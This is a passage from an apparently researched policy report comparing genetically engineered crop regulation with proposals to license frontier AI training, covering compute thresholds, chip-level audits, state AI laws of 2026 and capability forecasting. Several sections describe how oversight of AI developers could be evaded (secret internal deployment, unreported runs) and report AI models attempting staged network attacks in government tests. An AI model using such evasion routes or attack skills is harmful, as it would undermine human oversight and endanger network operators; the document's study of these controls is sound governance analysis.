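On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California struck down the SECURE rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, a law firm's summary, gives two reasons. First, APHIS had dismissed, without sound analysis, concerns that engineered plants could become weeds, although it had raised the same concerns during nearly 15 years of earlier attempts to change the rules. Second, it had failed to analyze conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for changes achievable by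 conventional breeding. The court called these errors significant and found the rule "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision made without adequate reasoning.

As in the ice-minus and bentgrass cases, the court ruled on the agency's reasoning, not on whether the plants were dangerous. It also declined to apply the ruling retroactively, partly because at least 99 plants had already received exemptions.

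The older procedures returned in stages in 2025. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, permits and "Am I Regulated?" inquiries resumed on January 8, notifications on February 7 and petitions on March 3. Earlier exemptions stayed valid, so two similar plants could have different legal status depending on when their developers had written to the agency. Some gene-edited crops still did not need review, because the ruling restored the old trigger, which did not cover plants without pest DNA.

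### Europe redraws the line

Europe began with stricter rules. In 2018 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with newer gene-editing methods are GMOs under the 2001 directive, and that the directive's exemption for older mutation breeding doesn't cover them. A crop with a single planned edit therefore had to go through the full GMO procedure, even though breeders could use radiation to cause thousands of unknown mutations in seeds without following the GMO rules.

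In July 2023 the European Commission proposed a separate law for plants from "new genomic techniques", mainly gene editing and the transfer of genes between plants that could already interbreed. The proposal split these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants, with no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds, would count as equivalent to conventional plants and avoid most GMO requirements once an authority had confirmed that they qualified. Category 2 plants would stay under an adapted form of the GMO rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, subject to formal adoption by both. The agreement excluded herbicide-tolerant plants from Category 1.

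A limit of 20 changes is easy to check, which matters for a rule that decides when a permit is needed. But it is a crude measure of risk, because one edit could make a plant toxic and 20 could do nothing. The exclusion of herbicide tolerance makes more sense given Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, where the weedkillers accounted for the loss of wildlife. Under the European system, unlike the American rule, an official also checks the developer's claim before the plant loses its GMO status.

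The Commission's proposed Biotech Act, which was open for comment in summer 2026, would also loosen the rules for engineered microbes. Applied Microbiology International's *EU Directive on the Deliberate Release into the Environment*, a consultation paper from a scientific society, sets out the proposed changes to the 2001 directive. Marketing consents for engineered microbes outside food and feed would no longer expire. A new "low-risk" category would cover well-characterized microbes that belong to a group the European Food Safety Authority presumes safe and that have not acquired genes of concern, such as those for antibiotic resistance. The Commission would later work out a simplified procedure for these microbes.

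Developers of low-risk microbes could also ask to skip monitoring after sale. The Commission argues that these products often have short commercial lives, that renewals burden companies and officials, and that developers must report new information about risk anyway. But the reporting duty is only useful if somebody collects that information, and a developer whose consent has no renewal date and no monitoring can comply without collecting any.

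### What approval costs

Much of the pressure for exemptions comes from the cost of getting a crop approved. The most widely quoted figures come from surveys of large seed companies for CropLife International, their trade association. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of discovering, developing and authorizing a new engineered trait at $136 million and the time at about 13 years. In 2022 another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, put them at $115 million and 16.5 years.

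Regulatory work accounted for less than half of that money, about $35 million in the first survey and $43 million, or roughly 38 percent of the total, in the second. The companies that supplied the numbers want lighter rules and usually seek approval in many countries at once. In a 2007 *Nature Biotechnology* paper, Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford estimated compliance costs of roughly $6 million to $15 million for a type of engineered maize. The studies cover different periods and don't count all the same things, so the $43 million figure may not apply to a developer with one crop and one market.

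Still, these costs do favor large firms, because the cost of a safety study hardly depends on how much of the crop farmers will grow. Suppose approval costs $43 million and the developer earns $10 an acre from the trait each year. It would recover the money in less than a year on 5 million acres of maize, but would need 43 years on 100,000 acres of a vegetable. A large company can also afford to wait for the last foreign approval, as Monsanto and then Bayer did with MON 87411, while a small one may run out of money first.

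The short-lived SECURE rule offers some evidence for this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the USDA said that approvals under its revised process took about 41 days on average and that small and medium-sized firms were the main users. That suggests the older process had kept some of them out. The 41 days can't be compared directly with the 16.5 years, which include discovery, breeding and approvals abroad. A quick US exemption also doesn't oblige China or Japan to accept the grain.

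Small developers could sometimes get through the older system too. In the 1990s, public researchers from Cornell University and Hawaii won US approval for a papaya that resists ringspot virus, which was destroying Hawaii's crop. They had public money, and a single small industry badly needed the plant. No large company was likely to pay for the trait.

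## 2019 to 2026: proposals to license training and the laws that followed

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a developer to get permission before a training run. But researchers have proposed such a requirement in some detail, and governments have adopted parts of their proposals. A few writers used gene technology as a model.

### Borrowing from gene technology

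Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms* (2019) describes GMOs in terms that also fit AI. Supporters promise longer lives, less poverty and countless inventions, and most scientists and policy elites consider the technology safe. It still raises hard ethical issues, and some commentators warn that careless or malicious use could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. The essay is more a warning about politics than a plan for regulation. Expert confidence did not end the public argument over GMOs, and it probably won't end the one over AI.

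Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). Vermeer drew general lessons about agreeing on norms, cooperation between government and industry, and how controlling physical things differs from controlling information. The last lesson matters most for training runs, because a government can count chips and data centers but has to control a file once a run has finished.

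In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, under which developers would decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. The Australian lawyers Powles and Yusoff object in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* that this is still self-regulation. They want an AI regulator modelled on Australia's Gene Technology Regulator, with protection as its only mission, expert committees to assess the risks, and public consultation before a release. They answer the objection that AI is already everywhere by arguing that molecular biology is too, and that the Regulator copes by moving harmless work into more lightly regulated categories.

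Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), makes the longer case, mainly about AI in health care, such as tools that diagnose disease or set insurance prices. Yusoff praises the Australian system for separating scientific assessment from politics and for never weighing a GMO's economic benefits against its risks. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies that supply the systems.

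Neither text contains a scheme for training runs, and two features of the Australian model would be awkward for one. First, Powles and Yusoff would regulate a new technology until it has a record of harmless use. Frontier developers often replace a model within a year, so by the time the record exists, it may describe a model that few people still use. Second, a regulator who may consider only risks, not benefits, would find it hard to approve any model more capable than the last. Ignoring benefits is easier with crops, because the applicant can offer a different one.

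In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, R. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, describes her field's approach as regulating the applications of genome editing rather than the technology itself. Under the same approach to AI, a government would regulate a tool for hospitals or banks but not the training run. A training permit only makes sense if making the model is risky even before anyone uses it.

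### Designs for a license

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue for regulating frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly. The group included people from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They recommend that governments develop safety standards and require companies to report what they are building. They add that licensing could prevent violations that fines would punish only afterward.

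The group thought a license to deploy might not be enough, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. A company might also keep a model to itself and use it to create intellectual property to sell. A license to develop could require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

Permission at this stage has precedents in the United States. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest a future standard against large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. This is close to the step-by-step principle, but they do not say how large a jump would be too large.

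They thought licensing would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, and only if there were evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter rules looked inadequate. Licensing the models of 2023, which were far weaker than today's, could be excessive. A regulator would first need tests that work and staff who understand them, or it would depend on the companies it oversees. They also warned that licensing can entrench large companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

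Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) turns the idea into a procedure. It is modeled on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and it puts a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in charge. The agency would have to approve each step:

1. **Ideation.** The company reports how much training compute it plans to use. Most projects that plan 10^26 operations or fewer leave the process here, though the agency can keep one that is just under the line or has an unusual design.
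2. **Before training.** The company applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model and the training data, gives a timetable, predicts how the model will score at several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), and sets out its safety measures and the security of its data centers. A board of outside experts and agency officials checks all this.
3. **Training.** The company tests the checkpoints and compares the scores with its predictions. Meanwhile the agency draws up a "certification basis", the list of requirements the finished model must meet, and the company plans an experiment for each one.
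4. **Showing compliance.** The company carries out the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency specifies how the company may deploy it.
5. **After deployment.** The company keeps up the required safeguards, and the agency can recall the model.

The third step lets the agency intervene during training, which a simple yes or no beforehand would not. If the model does better than predicted, the company has to revise its forecast and may have to tighten security. The board can also pause the run. Salvador's example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. Companies would have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high would mean paying for unnecessary security, and forecasting too low would risk a pause.

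The weak point is the list of requirements. Aircraft rules are specific. One requires that a twin-engine plane that has reached 400 feet after takeoff be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Nobody has a comparable number for how much help a model may give to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Salvador recognizes this and suggests starting with broad principles, then making them more specific as the agency gains experience. The agency could also add special conditions for new features, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. That is sensible, but the first companies to apply would train a very expensive model without knowing exactly which requirements it must meet.

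Salvador treats internal use as a form of deployment. A model that only trusted employees use might face fewer requirements, for example on bias, but the company would still need approval. In principle, this covers the period between a permit to train and a permit to release, but Salvador lists secret internal deployment among the main enforcement problems.

Belfield's proposal, which moves from notification to risk assessment and then to approval of each run, covers enforcement in more detail. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized reports on how companies were using the chips. They could also send cryptographic puzzles to chips at random. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about the work. Companies that refused oversight could lose the right to assemble such large numbers of advanced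 chips. Later, an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that countries were applying similar rules.

All of this relies on frontier training staying large, expensive and easy to see. Belfield acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributing training across many sites changed that.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposed a stricter system in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It would sort training into tiers by computing power, with tighter control in the higher tiers and a ceiling that private developers could not exceed. The ceiling makes this a different kind of proposal from stage gates, because no evidence would let a private developer pass it.

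### The comparison with drug approval

Many people who call for licensing have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what makes drug approval work and whether AI has the same features. Carpenter has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, so the comparison is more exact than most.

They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The two support each other, because a company that needs the regulator's consent has a strong reason to test the way the regulator wants. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from new products, so they expect to apply again and try to keep a good reputation with the regulator. Frontier AI developers, who depend heavily on their next model, are probably in a similar position.

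Drug approval also relies on features that AI models lack. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, whereas a model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product. Regulators can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

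The larger difficulty is knowing what to test for. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, how to measure the damage and roughly what it leads to. Some dangers of AI are familiar, but nobody can give them a probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, with bank stress tests. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

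Oversight is also weak. The US government employs more than 60,000 bank examiners but has no similar workforce for AI. Even the FDA struggles to hold companies to their promises after it approves a drug. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 promises to conduct follow-up studies. Finally, a developer might train a model in secret, or in a country with looser rules.

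Carpenter and Ezell raise objections to approval regulation for AI, but argue that the conditions for it can develop over time, as they did for drugs. In 1906 the US government gained the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not to approve them first. It began requiring approval before sale in 1938 and proof that a drug works in 1962, while doctors and statisticians were learning how to run proper trials. Registration and reporting rules for AI could provide some of the same experience. On secrecy, they point out that a large training run is hard to hide from the company that supplies the computers. They also doubt that countries must compete to have the weakest rules, since European drug regulation gradually became as strict as American regulation, or stricter.

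When regulators learn slowly, people can be harmed before the rules improve. The 1938 law followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. Salvador recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Inspectors could not recover a model's weights after publication. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks, if they materialized, could create a situation that is hard to escape, and that such risks may call for stricter rules from the start. They add that an unreleased model is still worth stealing, unlike a failed drug on a shelf.

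A training permit mostly avoids their objection about the changing product, because a training run has a planned start, a planned size and a named company behind it. But testing becomes a bigger problem, because the model does not exist yet.

### Training compute as a trigger

A permit system also needs a criterion for which runs require a permit, and nearly all these proposals use training compute. The figure is available before a run, an auditor can check it, and a high threshold spares almost everyone the paperwork. The US government chose 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order, and the European Union chose 10^25 in its AI Act.

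Then developers found other ways to make models more capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. It beat earlier models at mathematics and programming without the huge increase in training compute that many people had expected. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws built around pre-training may become less effective just as new risks appear. Caputo thought that pre-training might be reaching its limits for lack of data, but the argument requires only that other methods also matter, which they clearly do.

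*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest case against the compute trigger. One objection is that the trigger misses capable models. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming a few months after o1 came out, and it probably used far fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A model can also do better on many tasks with more computation per answer. The developer or user sets that amount after training, so a permit application would not show it.

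A fixed threshold also eventually covers too many models. As computing gets cheaper, models that are no longer at the frontier will exceed it. *Certified Safe* gives an example of how fast efficiency improves. A model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to solve this problem by covering only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. A cost minimum exempts small companies, but also small models that are dangerous.

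The third objection is that nobody agrees on which computation to count. Developers restart crashed runs, try methods that fail, and often use one model to write training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation for each of these. They also ask about a model that discovers a more efficient design for its successor, so that training the successor takes less computation than the threshold.

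Even the basic division matters. They report estimates from 2025 that post-training used 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute. Take 15 percent, and suppose a developer plans 8.6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training:

**total = 8.6 × 10^25 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.01 × 10^26 operations**

The run exceeds the American threshold only if the law counts post-training, and is otherwise well under it. A company that wanted to avoid a review would therefore have reason to argue that post-training shouldn't count. California's law counts both initial training and post-training, but another state could decide differently.

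These objections are strong against using compute to measure danger, but weaker against using it to decide who has to apply. A trigger can be crude if the review behind it is good, and a run of 10^26 operations is still a major project that few organizations can afford. The real gap is the small models that the threshold misses. One remedy is a second trigger based on what a model can do, as in the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold. But capabilities make a poor trigger on their own. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a company that falls under regulation when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. A capability trigger also comes too late to decide who needs a permit to train.

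### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The figure is an illustration, and they take no position on how strict the rules should be.

They think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug company. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so the government supervises the bank itself, whereas a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. Some of their examples of dangers that a rule about individual models would miss are persuasive. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a rival state build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might match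 one large model, although none of them reaches the threshold alone.

They also reject regulating only how people use AI. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. Rules about use also come too late for a danger that arises during training, and users are badly placed to detect it.

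A company trigger would still miss a team that spends $900 million and anyone who gets a finished model cheaply. It also lacks something a staged permit needs, a fixed point for a decision. A supervisor who watches a company all year can ask about anything, but nothing obliges the company to stop and wait for an answer.

A law could combine the two ideas by using spending or revenue to decide which companies it covers, then requiring those companies to seek approval for particular runs. That would end most arguments over whether a model is just above or below a threshold, because a covered company would have to submit plans for all its major runs, including those for small models it considers important. The American state laws already combine the two kinds of trigger, though they do not require any approval.

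### Limits in the US Constitution

An American licensing law would be challenged in court, because the First Amendment protects free speech and a model's main product is text. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) try to predict how judges would rule.

They expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, since engineers write, read and discuss them with each other, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine that no person can read. They think text that someone produces with a model will probably count as that person's speech, as a pamphlet does. All of this is uncertain because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In the best-known lower-court case, from the 1990s, the courts sided with an academic who needed a license to publish an encryption program, but the decision does not bind the whole country.

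If the First Amendment does apply, a license is a "prior restraint", meaning that the government restricts speech before it happens. Courts can still accept a licensing system that has four safeguards:

- The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
- The agency decides promptly.
- The applicant can appeal to a court.
- The government carries the burden of justifying a refusal.

The last safeguard conflicts with most of the proposals. *Certified Safe* would make the company demonstrate that its model meets every requirement, and would keep the model contained if the evidence is inconclusive. The constitutional rule would instead make the government explain why it refused. A law could perhaps satisfy both by requiring the government to show only that the company failed a published test. Clear standards would then matter even more, and AI regulators don't yet have many.

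A court might not require the safeguards if it treated the license as a rule about the time, place and manner of speech, which applies whatever the speaker says. The government would then have to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. But a test for whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on the content of the text, so a court could apply a much harder standard, under which the rule would have to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary.

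Mark and Scher think a licensing law could pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Judges can therefore accept a restriction based on future harm. Mark and Scher expect a court to find the risk of biological weapons more persuasive than the risk of losing human control over AI, which may seem too speculative.

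Most of this concerns release. A permit to train would probably be easier to defend in court, because a company running calculations on its own chips has not yet said anything to anyone. A ban on publishing research, such as a training method, would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A judge accepted such an argument in 1979 and stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

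Mark and Scher conclude that the biggest problem for licensing is ordinary administrative law, not speech. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of major importance, so an agency could not simply create a licensing system under an old statute. Even with a new statute, the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. The agency would also have to say when, if ever, a company becomes entitled to train a model, because the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes an entitlement away.

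### What the law requires in December 2026

The 2023 US executive order required companies to give the government some notice of training by reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to put security, a shutdown capability and a written safety plan in place before they started to train a large model, but it would not have required them to get the state's approval.

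The EU AI Act comes closest to a rule about training. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training has finished, but they don't have to wait for a reply. As Caputo describes, developers of these models must also evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

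Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

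| Rule | Status | Main demands | What it gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice of models above 10^25 operations; risk assessment; incident reports | Nothing in advance, though the Commission can have a released model restricted or withdrawn |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework; incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing |
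| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other states, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Nothing |
| US "voluntary framework" | Set up under a June 2026 executive order | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Release, in practice but not in law |
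| Export-control action against Anthropic | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Withdrawal of its two most advanced models | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill | None unless it becomes law | Nothing |

None of these rules requires permission to train a model or to use it internally. The state laws require a company to publish what it will do and then report what went wrong, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. These disclosures are useful to a future regulator, as Carpenter and Ezell hoped lighter rules would be. But a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it may be in full compliance.

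The only real control applies when a model is released, and the US government established it without a licensing law. The June 2026 executive order says it creates no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

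That description seems fair, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat a request as voluntary. The arrangement shows that a government can act within days, which partly answers the worry about slow procedures. It does much worse on the constitutional safeguards that Mark and Scher describe, starting with clear standards. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so developers have no published test they can consult to learn what evidence would satisfy the government.

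## 2020 to 2026: predicting what a training run will produce

A regulator that approves a training run in advance has to rely on a forecast. Developers can forecast quite accurately how well the finished model will predict text. They are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do, and most published forecasts of 2025 and 2026 turned out too low.

### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper, fitted smooth curves to the way a language model's error falls as the model gets larger and trains for longer. The usual formula today comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

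**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

- **L** is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if the model was certain and right.
- **N** is the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
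- **A/N^α** is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, and **B/D^β** the extra error from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these errors are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink.

To find the five constants, a developer trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, records the final loss of each, and adjusts the constants until the formula matches. It can then put in the N and D of the large run. Suppose the fit gives E = 1.7, A = B = 400, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

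**L = 1.7 + 0.033 + 0.075 ≈ 1.81**

A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, would need a hundredth of the computation and have a loss of 1.92. Using a hundred times as much computation therefore raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token from about 15 percent to about 16 percent. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether the larger model can break into a company's network.

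The constants hold only for one way of building a model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that generate text by a different process, and recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data for a given amount of computation. The small runs also need good settings, so *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the formula only to the best run for each combination of model size and data. A regulator should ask to see the small runs behind a forecast and check that the developer plans to train the large model in the same way. Even then, the formula covers only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

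### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if small models lack them and larger ones have them, which means they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero through several increases in size and then improved sharply. These findings supported one of the main arguments for licensing, that dangerous abilities can appear without warning.

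In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step has the same chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
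|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11 to 60 percent. Scoring only completed tasks would therefore make steady progress on each step look like a leap.

This explanation probably accounts for many of the published jumps, but the jumps still matter. A criminal who wants to break into a network needs the whole attack to work, so the leap from 11 to 60 percent puts the victim in more danger even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Schaeffer's point is more useful as advice to testers than as reassurance, because testers can get some warning by scoring the steps.

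One real example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its simulated attack on a small company network, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from April 2026, completed 22 on average and finished in three of ten attempts. The average of 16 was a sign that a full attack might not be far off. But real steps are not equally hard, and if a model always gets stuck at one of them, its average is little help in predicting how far a successor will go once it gets past that step.

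By 2026 the evidence lay between the two positions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen measures remove some but not all of the irregularity in task results. Some scores fall as models grow, and others fall and then recover.

### From loss to task scores

Researchers have since tried to predict scores on particular tasks, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

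*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports much better results from a neural network trained on the training histories of openly available models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percent on average, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data.

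Those errors are small, but an average over 66 tasks can hide a large error on one of them, and a regulator would care much more about a few dangerous tasks than about the rest. The method also needs results from a run that has already started, so it would help more with a decision during training than before it.

Simpler forecasts can work too, under narrow conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple curve in training compute when researchers hold other things constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a finding that pre-training loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and designs if the training data stays the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a formula with two constants that predicts accuracy from compute, once models do better than chance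 on the task.

Frontier developers rarely meet these conditions because they tend to change their data and methods between model generations. The requirement that models already beat chance is a particular problem, since it rules out forecasts of an ability that no existing model has shown.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The longest record of overall progress comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

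Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. So an extrapolation from 2023 would have failed within about a year, because the gains came from a method it did not include.

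The faster trend then held for about two years. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Epoch's newsletter described as above the earlier trend. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score would have reached about 168 by then, so the model reached 174 roughly half a year early, which is a modest error for a forecast of general ability.

But a model's place on the index is a poor guide to any particular ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index that month. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees when given tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 17 points lower than Fable 5.2's.

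Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger surprise in cybersecurity. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software. Skeptics suspected that the model's abilities were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

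Most of those benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw in software. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview had also become much better at finding flaws. At 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Two months after the model's release, Epoch still couldn't say how much better it had become at finding flaws, so a forecast made before training could hardly have given the size of that improvement precisely.

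The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was on trend, given the passage of time and the model's size, since Anthropic had again become able to train larger models. If that's right, outsiders who extrapolated by date were bound to miss the jump, but a regulator might have predicted it, because an application for a training permit would state the model's planned size.

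Human forecasters did no better than the trend lines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were enormous:

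- In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September of that year.
- He expected 23 percent on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters did. The best score was 53 percent a year before that deadline.
- In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

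Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his forecasts. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can take about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

These misses are not independent, since a single mistake about the pace of progress would produce most of them. If progress slowed, the same forecasters' predictions might all be too high. They got some things right, including that there would be no large effects on economic growth and employment so far.

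Some other forecasts for the same period were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the median was 20 points too low. A regulator in early 2025 would have had no good way to know which forecasters to believe, or that they would be right about mathematics and wrong about hacking.

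### Zero Energy

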